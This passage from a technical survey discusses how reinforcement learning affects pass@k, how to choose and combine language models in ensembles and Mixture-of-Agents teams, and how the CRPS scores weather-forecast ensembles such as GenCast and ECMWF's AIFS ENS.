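ProRL was trained for longer than usual and on several domains, and its developers argue that such training extends what a model can solve. Yuan and colleagues found some support for this when they followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, mostly early on, but the model lost more problems than it gained as training continued, which hid the gains in the overall score. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also reports a modest improvement in reasoning from sustained training. However, it also examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. ProRL fell behind its base model in Yang's test,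 so long training doesn't reliably prevent the reversal.

Another reply is that a base model may reach correct answers by wrong reasoning, which would exaggerate its success over many attempts. This is a serious concern when answers are easy to guess. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition often used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

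Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. In one set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but the base models don't seem to have relied on guessing more than the trained ones. Luck is also unlikely to explain a reversal on code, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

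Better training can improve scores with both one attempt and many. Zhou's anchoring beat the base model and ordinary GRPO at every number of attempts in the table. Yuan and colleagues reduced or skipped updates on problems the model had already solved. Their method raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points and matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on four benchmarks. It gained less than GRPO at one attempt, though, scoring 37.1% rather than 39.6% on one olympiad benchmark. Bagirov and colleagues trained models to maximize the best score among k answers. In an experiment by Yang, a model that learned from written reference solutions stayed ahead of its base model up to 4,096 attempts, while four GRPO versions fell behind after about 200.

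Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models training that changes how often a system uses each of its strategies but doesn't improve the strategies themselves. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one of those problems. For example, suppose 60% of problems can be solved only with algebra and the other 40% only with geometry, and the right strategy always works. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. If training makes it use algebra 80% of the time, pass@1 rises to 56%, but pass@8 falls to 93.3%.

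That loss needn't change which model does better on average. Liu shows that the base model must eventually overtake the trained one if, in addition, the base model's hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, a model can switch to it without loss. The improvements at both ends don't contradict the theorem, because real training may improve the strategies themselves, and gains on some problems can outweigh a loss on a few others.

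### Changes that pass@k cannot detect

A stable pass@k doesn't mean that training has preserved the variety of a model's answers. Two models that are right equally often have the same pass@k, even if one repeats a single correct proof and the other uses ten different ones.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues showed how much this can hide in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (October 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO and, separately, by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct answer to each problem. They ran each method three times.

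| Measure | GRPO | Fine-tuning on own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in different answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Variety of wording in correct solutions | 0.436 | 0.512 |
| pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

(Variety of wording is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct.)

Every GRPO run reduced the variety of answers and every fine-tuning run increased it, but pass@8 and pass@32 showed no clear difference. Much of the change in the number of different answers reflects accuracy, since a model that makes more mistakes has more chances to give different wrong answers. The difference in wording among correct solutions is better evidence of a change in variety, and it remained at about 14% after the researchers cut the solutions to equal length.

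The study also shows why an evaluator should include the starting model in the comparison. On hard competition problems, GRPO beat fine-tuning at one and two attempts but was no better than the model before training. It led because fine-tuning had made the model about three points worse.

### Choosing k

The value of k should match the number of attempts users will actually make. In Zhou's results, someone who can make ten attempts should choose the GRPO model over the base model, regardless of how the two compare at 256. The base model needs about five attempts to match the GRPO model's performance in one. If requests get different numbers of attempts, the score should be an average of pass@k weighted by how often each number occurs. If one model costs twice as much per attempt, the fair comparison is between its pass@5 and the cheaper model's pass@10.

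Yue and colleagues chose large values of k to find out which problems a model could solve at all, and they say they weren't measuring practical usefulness. A developer choosing a base model for further training might care about the limits of what it can solve, but most users won't.

The checker matters as much as the budget, because pass@k assumes that someone will recognise a correct answer whenever one appears. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share f of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. That answer is correct with probability

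p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (f = 10%), the final answer is correct 81% of the time on a problem that the model solves in 30% of attempts. On a problem it solves in 1% of attempts, the final answer is correct 9% of the time, although pass@256 is 92%. Raising that 9% to half would require a checker that accepts no more than about 1% of wrong answers. A weak checker is therefore most likely to lose the rare solutions that give base models their advantage. When the checker is weak, evaluators should run the whole procedure, including the checker, and score the answer the user receives. If there is no way to choose between attempts, they should use pass@1.

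The evaluator should make at least k attempts per problem rather than extrapolate from fewer. Success rates of 0.1% and 0.001% look much the same after 256 attempts, since both usually produce no correct answers, but over 4,096 attempts they produce at least one correct answer 98% and 4% of the time. Once each problem has had as many attempts as the largest k of interest, adding problems helps more than adding attempts at the same ones. In one of Yang's simulations, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each detected a real loss 88% of the time, while 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each, the same total number of attempts, detected it 49% of the time.

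## Choose members for an ensemble or a team

A user who wants several outputs can get them from different models, then combine them into one answer with an average, a vote, a judge or another model. The models with the best average scores don't always make the best team.

### The ambiguity decomposition

For numerical predictions, an exact formula gives the value of disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for ensembles that average the predictions of several neural networks. Suppose member i predicts vᵢ, the ensemble predicts the average v̄, and the true value is y. Each member's error then has two parts:

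vᵢ − y = (vᵢ − v̄) + (v̄ − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members produces a cross term, 2(v̄ − y) times the average of (vᵢ − v̄). That average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

(v̄ − y)² = average of (vᵢ − y)² − average of (vᵢ − v̄)²

The ensemble's squared error is the members' average squared error minus their spread around the ensemble's prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby call this spread the ambiguity. The formula also holds for weighted averages if the weights add up to 1.

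Suppose the true value is 10 and two teams of three make these predictions:

| Predictions | Ensemble's prediction | Members' average squared error | Ambiguity | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 7, 13, 11.5 | 10.5 | 6.75 | 6.5 | 0.25 |

The second team has worse members on average but makes a much better prediction, because its members' errors fall on both sides of the truth. Ranking the teams by their members' average scores gives the wrong order.

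Ambiguity is never negative, so an averaging ensemble's error is never higher than its members' average error, but it can be much higher than the best member's error. If the true value were 14, the second team's ambiguity would still be 6.5, but its members' average error would be 18.75, so the ensemble's error would be 12.25. The member that predicted 13 would have an error of only 1, and the team of three 12s would have an error of 4.

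Ambiguity can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Since the ensemble's error can't be negative, the members' average error must be at least as large as their ambiguity, so strong disagreement on an input proves that some members are badly wrong about it. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose which examples to label next. Agreement doesn't prove that the members are right, as the example of the three 12s shows.

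### Own score and marginal contribution

In the second team, the member that predicts 11.5 has the best individual score, but dropping it lowers the ensemble's error from 0.25 to 0 because 7 and 13 average 10. Dropping the member that predicts 7, which is tied for the worst score, raises the error to 5.06. On a single question this is luck, but an evaluator can make the same comparison over many questions to measure a member's marginal contribution, which is the team's score with the member minus its score without it.

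Xu, Hutter and colleagues compared this measure with ordinary rankings of SAT solvers in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* (2012). SAT solvers are programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Their router, SATzilla, measures features of a formula and predicts which solver will handle it best. They rebuilt it from the non-portfolio solvers in the 2011 SAT competition, then left out each solver in turn.

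| Category of formulas | Solver | Solved alone | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted | Clasp2 | 67.4% | 2.7% |
| Crafted | Sol | 52.5% | 8.1% |
| Application | Glucose2 | 85.0% | 0.4% |
| Application | MPhaseSAT64 | 79.4% | 1.6% |
| Random | Sparrow | 73.6% | 4.9% |
| Random | MPhaseSAT_M | 73.0% | 0.2% |

(Percentages are of the formulas that at least one of the solvers could solve.)

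Sol came 11th of 24 in its category of the competition but contributed more to the SATzilla portfolio than any other solver. Glucose2 won its category, but removing it from the portfolio hardly reduced performance. For the 15 solvers in the crafted category, the published figures give a rank correlation of only about 0.32 between how well a solver did alone and how much it contributed to the portfolio.

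The percentages make the application results look like stronger evidence than they are. Only about 253 of those formulas were solvable, so 0.4% is one formula and 1.6% is four. Sol's 8.1% is about 18 formulas, which is harder to attribute to chance.

A versatile solver can contribute little to a portfolio. MPhaseSAT_M did well both on formulas that have a solution and on those that don't, but specialists beat it on each kind. How often a portfolio uses a solver is also a poor guide to its value. EagleUP accounted for 51.3% of the random formulas that SATzilla solved, but its marginal contribution was only 2.2%, because similar solvers could have solved nearly all of them without it.

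Marginal contribution can undervalue members that duplicate each other. Two versions of a solver called March contributed 0.0% and 0.2% individually, because each could replace the other, but together they contributed 4.0%. Dropping every member with a score near zero would remove them both. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues) proposes averaging a member's contribution over every order in which the members could join. Suppose two identical solvers solve the same 60 problems and a third solves ten others. The marginal contributions are 0, 0 and 10, while the Shapley values are 30, 30 and 10.

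The Shapley value divides credit for the whole team's results among its members. The marginal contribution is the right figure for deciding whether to drop one particular member now, and it is correctly zero for a duplicate.

### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

Language models write text, which nobody can average like numbers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, had several models, the proposers, each answer a request. Another model, the aggregator, then read all the answers and wrote a new one. The process can repeat in layers. Six open models in three layers scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. (The benchmark uses a GPT-4 judge to compare answers with a reference model's and corrects for length.)

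To test whether mixing models mattered, Wang and colleagues compared six different proposers with six samples from one model, both in a two-layer setup. The mixed team scored 61.3%, and the single model's samples scored 56.7%.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They took all six samples from WizardLM, the strongest of the same six models. This method, which they call Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixed team and 53.1% for WizardLM alone.

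The results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues don't name the model behind their 56.7%, but a table elsewhere in their paper gives the same figure for Qwen1.5-110B as a proposer. That table also gives 63.8% for WizardLM, which is higher than the mixed team's 61.3%. So the 2024 data already seem to contain the Self-MoA result, and the two groups probably disagreed because one had sampled from a weaker model.

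That table also separates three abilities that a single leaderboard score combines.

| Model | Own score | As proposer | As aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 8x22B | 51.3% | 63.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6% | 53.3% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9% | 54.8% | 48.4% |
| DBRX | 25.4% | 55.1% | 41.5% |

The rank correlation between a model's own score and its value as a proposer is about 0.49. Llama is the second-best proposer but the second-worst aggregator, so a team builder should test each model in the role it will have.

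Li and colleagues then varied the proposers and the temperature to produce about 70 mixtures for each of three benchmarks. They measured the proposers' average accuracy and the variety of their answers (by Vendi score). Both helped, but accuracy helped more. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in variety.

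Mixing models should work best when they are about equally good at different things. Li and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks, each led by a different model. The best two of 13 mixtures beat Self-MoA by 0.17 and 0.35 points, margins small enough that they could be due to chance when picking the best of 13. Using the strongest model for each benchmark scored 2.7 points higher than the best mixture. When the user can tell the tasks apart, giving each one to the model that does it best may work better than combining models.

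Whether an ensemble benefits from unusual answers also depends on the task. In *Balancing Act*, Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues (2025) removed the two proposals that differed most in meaning from the others before passing the rest to the aggregator. The score rose from 55.2% to 56.4% on a difficult mathematics benchmark but fell from 59.5% to 58.7% on AlpacaEval, which uses open-ended requests. Unusual answers to mathematics problems are often mistakes, while those to open-ended requests may contain something the aggregator can use.

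### Selector quality and its threshold

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the dispute is really about how teams combine their answers. They define the quality of a selector by how much of the available gain it captures. Let M be the average quality of the team's candidates and O the average quality of the best candidate for each task. If the selector's choices have average quality Q, then

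s = (Q − M) / (O − M)

A random choice has s = 0 and a perfect selector has s = 1. If the best single model averages μ, the team beats it only when s is above

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the best single model averages 0.70, the team's candidates average 0.65, and the best candidate for each task averages 0.80. The threshold is then 0.05 / 0.15, or one third. The team averages 0.68 with a selector at s = 0.2, which is worse than the single model, and 0.725 with one at s = 0.5, which is better.

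The formula follows from the definition of s, so no experiment could refute it for a given team. It becomes a prediction only if a selector's quality stays about the same from one team to another. That may not hold, because close candidates are harder to tell apart.

The experiment had three agents do the same 42 tasks, ranging from code design to poetry and ethics, in each of five conditions. Three judge models chose the winning answer in three of the conditions. In the fourth, the agents voted on the answers, and in the fifth, Claude Sonnet combined the answers into a new one. The win rate compares the result with one answer from Claude Opus, and 0.5 means they were equally good.

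| Agents | How they reach one answer | Original win rate | Win rate with independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges choose | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges choose | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus three times | Judges choose | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet synthesises | 0.179 | 0.312 |

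In the original results, the same judges chose the answers and scored them, so the scores partly reflected the preferences behind the selection. When two models that had not helped choose the answers scored them instead, the win rate of the team with GPT-5.4 fell from 0.810 to 0.611, and its lead over the single model shrank by almost two thirds. The order of the conditions barely changed, which supports the direction of the effect, but the independent scores give a better estimate of its size. That estimate is still uncertain because the two independent judges scored 77% and 50% of their comparisons as ties.

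The choice of baseline could also explain part of the lead. Opus might not have been the strongest model on these tasks, and a team containing a stronger one could beat it without any benefit from diversity. Maryanskyy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the teams with the best individual member.

The top condition surprisingly includes Haiku, a small, cheap model. The researchers, who call the finding exploratory, suggest that a weak candidate makes the best one stand out. But Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, so the experiment can't show whether adding Haiku or removing GPT-5.4 improved the result.

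Adding a weak member usually has a cost that depends on the selector. If M and O are the values before a member joins and M′ and O′ the values after, the team's expected quality changes by

s(O′ − O) + (1 − s)(M′ − M)

Suppose the team in the example adds a fourth member that averages 0.55. The team's average falls from 0.65 to 0.625. If the new member's occasional good answers raise O from 0.80 to 0.82, the team improves only when s is above about 0.56.

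### Synthesis and repeated samples

The six models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 37.1% alone, and the best scored 51.3%, but their synthesised answers scored 61.3%. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that synthesis has a selector quality of about zero, which means that a synthesised answer is no better than the average candidate. That may describe their own experiment, but it doesn't fit earlier ones such as Wang and colleagues'.

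They also write that neither earlier group varied the method of aggregation, but Wang and colleagues compared synthesis with having the aggregator choose one of the proposals, and synthesis clearly won. Their selector was a 2024 model and may have chosen badly. In the 2026 experiment, a model from the tier below Opus in Anthropic's range wrote the synthesised answers, which may be part of why they lost to Opus.

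*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026) suggests that synthesis can fail because the merging model drops much of the detail. The study compared 12 ways of producing software designs over 520 runs. Three of them merged independent designs, and these scored 3.66, 3.75 and 4.33 out of 5, below the 4.51 of a single attempt. The merging model received about 25,000 tokens and wrote only about 5,000. A second model was more useful as a critic. Designs scored 4.61 when a different model reviewed them and 4.49 when the same model did.

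The more important assumption is that samples from one model hardly differ. If so, even a perfect selector can gain little by choosing among them, and a team of identical models performs like a single one. As evidence, Maryanskyy and colleagues report that when all three answers came from Opus, all 756 verdicts from independent judges were ties. But a tie may only mean that the judges couldn't see a difference, and one of the three judges called almost everything a tie.

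The assumption is wrong for checkable problems, since extra attempts improved results in Zhou's experiment. Self-MoA also contradicts it for tasks where answers aren't strictly checked, since six samples from WizardLM raised the model's score from 53.1% to 65.7%.

The threshold changes once repeated samples differ. Let the best of three samples from the single model average Oₕ. If the selector is equally good with both teams, the mixed team wins only when s is above

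(μ − M) / [(O − M) − (Oₕ − μ)]

In the example, the threshold is one third if the samples are identical. If the best of three averages 0.76, the threshold rises to 0.05 / 0.09, or about 0.56. If the best of three averages 0.80, the threshold reaches 1, so the mixed team can't win even with a perfect selector. A fair test therefore compares the mixed team with the same number of samples from the best single model, using the same selector for both.

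### Diversity in deep ensembles

Ambiguity lowers an ensemble's error, so building members that disagree can improve the ensemble, as it does with decision trees. A random forest gives each tree different data and features, which makes individual trees worse but the forest better.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested the idea on nearly 600 ensembles of neural networks that classify images and other data. They needed a more general version of the ambiguity decomposition, which holds for any strictly convex loss: an ensemble's loss equals its members' average loss minus a Jensen gap. Here the gap measures disagreement between members, whereas CAFE's gap measures the spread of reconstructed stress.

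In one study, adding a training term that rewarded disagreement between members improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Penalising disagreement instead did ensembles of large networks little harm and sometimes helped them.

Abe and colleagues attribute this to the predictions that large networks already get right. Suppose three networks each give the correct answer a probability of 0.95. They can hardly disagree without at least one of them getting worse. If their probabilities became more diverse, say 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, the average would fall to 0.85 and the ensemble's loss (the negative logarithm of that average) would rise from 0.05 to 0.17. Large networks are confident and correct on most inputs, so a general push for disagreement mostly affects predictions that it can only make worse.

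Combining networks with different designs can also add diversity without this drawback. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 further ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Ensembles that mixed designs did slightly better than others with members of similar quality. Using stronger members improved results much more, even though those members disagreed less. This fits the regression by Li and colleagues, in which quality also mattered more than variety.

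### Models that make the same mistakes

Teams of language models face the further problem that different models often fail in the same way. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives a formula for how many independent votes a team is worth. With N votes whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 effective votes, and adding more cannot raise the total above 3.3. The formula is closely related to ambiguity. If the members' errors average zero, have equal variance and are equally correlated, the squared error of the members' average is one member's squared error divided by the number of effective votes.

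Measured correlations are often higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to 1.9 to 2.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judge models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and did not meaningfully beat its best judge. Giving the more accurate judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

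*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examines which models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Picking the top of the leaderboard therefore tends to produce a team whose members make similar mistakes. Shared mistakes also affect judging, because a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and so overrates models weaker than itself.

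Voting is especially vulnerable to shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of knowledge that the vote missed. If the questions have four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

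Average correlation isn't enough to choose between teams, either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that teams with the same accuracies and pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members are wrong at once. In the example below, each team has three models that are each right half the time, and the errors of any two models on a team have a correlation of zero.

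| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the questions | All three right | All three wrong |
| The other three quarters | One right, two wrong | Two right, one wrong |
| Score with a perfect selector | 100% | 75% |
| Score with a majority vote | 25% | 75% |

(The vote assumes that wrong models give the same wrong answer.)

Team 1 is better with a perfect selector, but Team 2 is much better with a vote. The two teams would tie in any ranking based on accuracy and pairwise correlation. Real models also fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen found that all 67 recent models in a sample failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model of their correlations predicted 2.3%.

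Diversity can still be useful. Chen found that when members were equally good, a team with less correlated errors beat a Self-MoA team. But on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best one unless something could predict which model to trust on each question.

*Model Capability Dominates* describes an attempt to make one model's errors less alike by instructing it to use a different strategy for each vote, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. This didn't help, and the strength of the model mattered far more.

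### Adding or dropping a member

For an ensemble that averages numbers, a quick check can rule out many candidates. Take the typical size of the ensemble's errors and of the candidate's (the root mean square of each) and the correlation between them, computed without subtracting their means. Some positive weight for the candidate will improve the ensemble only if

correlation < ensemble's typical error / candidate's typical error

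If the ensemble is typically off by 2 and the candidate by 3, adding the candidate can reduce the ensemble's error only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.67. If the candidate gets the same weight as each of three existing members, the correlation must be below about 0.53. Krogh and Vedelsby note that the best weight for an existing member can also be zero, because it is too inaccurate or too similar to the others.

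No such shortcut exists for text, so the evaluator has to test the team with and without the member. The steps below apply to outputs that are either right or wrong.

1. Fix the way the team reaches one answer. A member that helps a selector can hurt a vote, so results from one don't carry over to the other.
2. Choose the baseline. It should be the best single model, with as many attempts or as large a budget as the team and the same selector.
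3. Run the team with and without the candidate on the same questions. Let g be the share of questions that only the larger team gets right and l the share that only the smaller team gets right. The marginal contribution is g − l.
4. Compare the contribution with its standard error, √((g + l − (g − l)²) / n) for n questions. If the candidate gains 3% of questions and loses 1%, the contribution of two points is 1.7 standard errors on 300 questions and 3.2 on 1,000.
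5. Replace the candidate with one more sample from the strongest member. If the team gains just as much, the extra attempt was useful but the new model wasn't.
6. To drop members, remove the one with the lowest contribution, then recompute the rest before removing another. Two near-copies may both score zero until one of them is gone.
7. Confirm the final team on new questions. The best of 20 candidates will usually look better on the questions used to choose it than it really is.

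With many candidates, testing every possible team is impractical. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) instead builds the team one member at a time, using mutual information (how much knowing the models' answers reduces uncertainty about the right one). This method can choose a weaker model over a stronger one whose answers add little information beyond those of the models already chosen.

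Abdulaal and colleagues use a simpler method, replacing the member that seems to help least with a copy of the one that seems to help most. They estimate each model's effect by dividing a change in the team's score among the models whose number of copies changed. After a single swap, this always assigns equal and opposite effects to the two models, so it can't show whether the added model helped or the removed one had been lowering the score. Testing the addition and the removal separately takes one more run and can distinguish these two effects.

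## Score forecasts on accuracy and spread together

Weather forecasters have long faced the conflict between average accuracy and useful variation, and they have a score that measures both. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass west of a town, at −1, or east of it, at +1. A forecast of 0 is off by 1 either way, so its squared error is 1. A forecaster who picks −1 or +1 at random is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, for an average squared error of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The forecast of 0 therefore scores better on average squared error, even though the storm never takes that path.

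Weather centres avoid choosing between accuracy and spread by issuing an ensemble, often of about 50 forecasts. Unlike the teams in the last section, an ensemble doesn't have to produce a single answer. Its spread is part of the forecast because it shows what else could happen.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome, then

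CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Lower is better. The table gives the averages for the storm.

| Forecast | Average distance to outcome | Half the average distance between draws | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 or +0.5, equal chance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −1 or +1, equal chance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 or +3, equal chance | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

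Adding spread improves the score only until the spread matches the real uncertainty. Beyond that point, the distance to the outcome grows faster than the credit for spread.

The CRPS is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. A proof in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) shows why. Let F(z) be the forecast probability of an outcome of at most z, and G(z) the true probability. Then

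expected CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz

The integral of G(1 − G) measures the uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, which is 0.5 for the storm. The other integral is zero only when the forecast matches the true distribution.

The formula must use distances rather than squares. With squares, it would reduce to the ambiguity decomposition and give the squared error of the ensemble's average, so forecasts of 0, of ±1 and of ±3 would all score 1.

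The CRPS of a single-valued forecast is its absolute error, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes, so evaluators can compare single forecasts and ensembles on one scale. They need to allow for ensemble size, though, because the simplest calculation pairs each member with itself as well as with the others, which understates the spread. A two-member ensemble drawn from the true storm probabilities would score 0.75 on average instead of 0.5. The "fair" CRPS leaves out the self-pairs and averages 0.5 at any ensemble size.

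### Why the forecast with the least squared error is too smooth

Many AI weather models learned from decades of past weather by minimising squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. By the law of total variance, these averages vary less than the weather itself whenever the outcome is uncertain.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much less. Suppose the weather has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecast has mean 0, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the weather. Then

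average squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

If the weather's standard deviation is set to 1, mean squared error is lowest when the forecast's standard deviation, σ, equals its correlation with the weather, ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as the weather has an error of 0.80, while one with a standard deviation of 0.6 has an error of 0.64. Small features such as local storms are the hardest to predict, so a model trained to minimize this error smooths them the most. The cause is what forecasters call the double penalty, in which a storm forecast in the wrong place counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it occurred.

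*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, describes the maps they produce as blurry. The maps do well on squared error but don't look like real weather. Subich and colleagues showed that the training objective largely caused the blurring. They further trained GraphCast, a leading model from Google DeepMind, with an objective that penalised wrong amounts of variation separately from poor correlation. The finest scale at which its forecasts had realistic detail improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

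Averages can also mislead when used in further calculations. If the wind will blow at 10 metres per second and is equally likely to come from the east or the west, the average wind is zero, although the speed is certain to be 10. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast* that GraphCast strongly underestimated wind speeds for this kind of reason.

### AI ensembles against physics-based ones

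Google DeepMind also built GenCast, which produces a range of realistic forecasts rather than their average. Price and colleagues compared it with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), then the best in operation. GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, each a combination of weather variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is).

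GraphCast's single forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's best single forecast or better. But an ensemble made by starting GraphCast from slightly different conditions beat ECMWF's ensemble on only 27% of targets. Ranking the systems by single forecasts would have given the wrong order for anyone who needed probabilities.

Later AI ensembles have improved on GenCast, often by training directly on the CRPS. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) introduced FGN (also known as WeatherNext 2), which had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. ECMWF put its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation in July 2025. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) report gains of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble, though the physics-based ensemble still forecast wind near the ground better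 when checked against weather stations. The US weather agency NOAA runs a hybrid ensemble of AI and physics-based members, which beat either kind alone in initial tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

Good ensembles no longer need much computing power. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, trained three small networks in a total of 2.7 days on one graphics chip. Their ensemble had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based one on 96% of 570 targets, though FGN was still 6.3% better on the main ones. The comparison with ECMWF somewhat favors Sonny-ENS because it started from a reconstruction of past weather that uses observations made after the forecast's start time. With the starting data available to forecasters at the time, its CRPS was 9% to 14% higher one day ahead, but less than 1.5% higher after day 10.

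### Extreme weather

Several earlier studies found that physics-based models were better at forecasting record heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue that these studies mostly compared unlike forecasts, because the AI models predicted the average while the physics-based forecast was a single run that doesn't average anything. Looking only at days when a record occurred makes the problem worse. In the storm example, someone who checked only the days when the storm passed at +1 would conclude that "always +1" was a perfect forecast.

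Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles on all land temperatures in 2022, with the thresholds for extremes fixed in advance. They included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services usually correct raw forecasts before issuing them.

| Ensemble | CRPS three days ahead, relative to uncorrected physics | Records hotter than every member | Records observed per record forecast |
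|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, uncorrected | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% lower | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 17% lower | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% lower | 9–17% | 0.97 |

More than half of WeatherNext 2's CRPS advantage over the raw physics-based ensemble would therefore disappear against the corrected one. The corrected ensemble also missed about as few records as the AI models did, but partly because its spread was too wide at the hot end. It forecast about 39% more records than occurred. Counting only missed records would not reveal this overforecasting, whereas proper scores for extremes put both AI models ahead.

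A user with one decision to make may need a narrower criterion than the CRPS, which adds up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities at every possible threshold. In an example from Price and colleagues, preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, so preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a heatwave exceeds 5%. An ensemble's value for this decision depends on how well it separates probabilities above 5% from those below. GenCast was worth 1.9 times as much as ECMWF's ensemble here, a much larger gap than one would expect from the CRPS.

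### Checking that spread matches error

If an ensemble is reliable, the outcome should look like one more member. Its typical distance from the ensemble's average should then equal the typical spread of the members. Forecasters check this with the spread–skill ratio:

ratio = √(average variance of the members) / root mean square error of the ensemble's average

(For an ensemble of M members, they multiply this by √((M + 1)/M), because the average of a few members is itself slightly off.)

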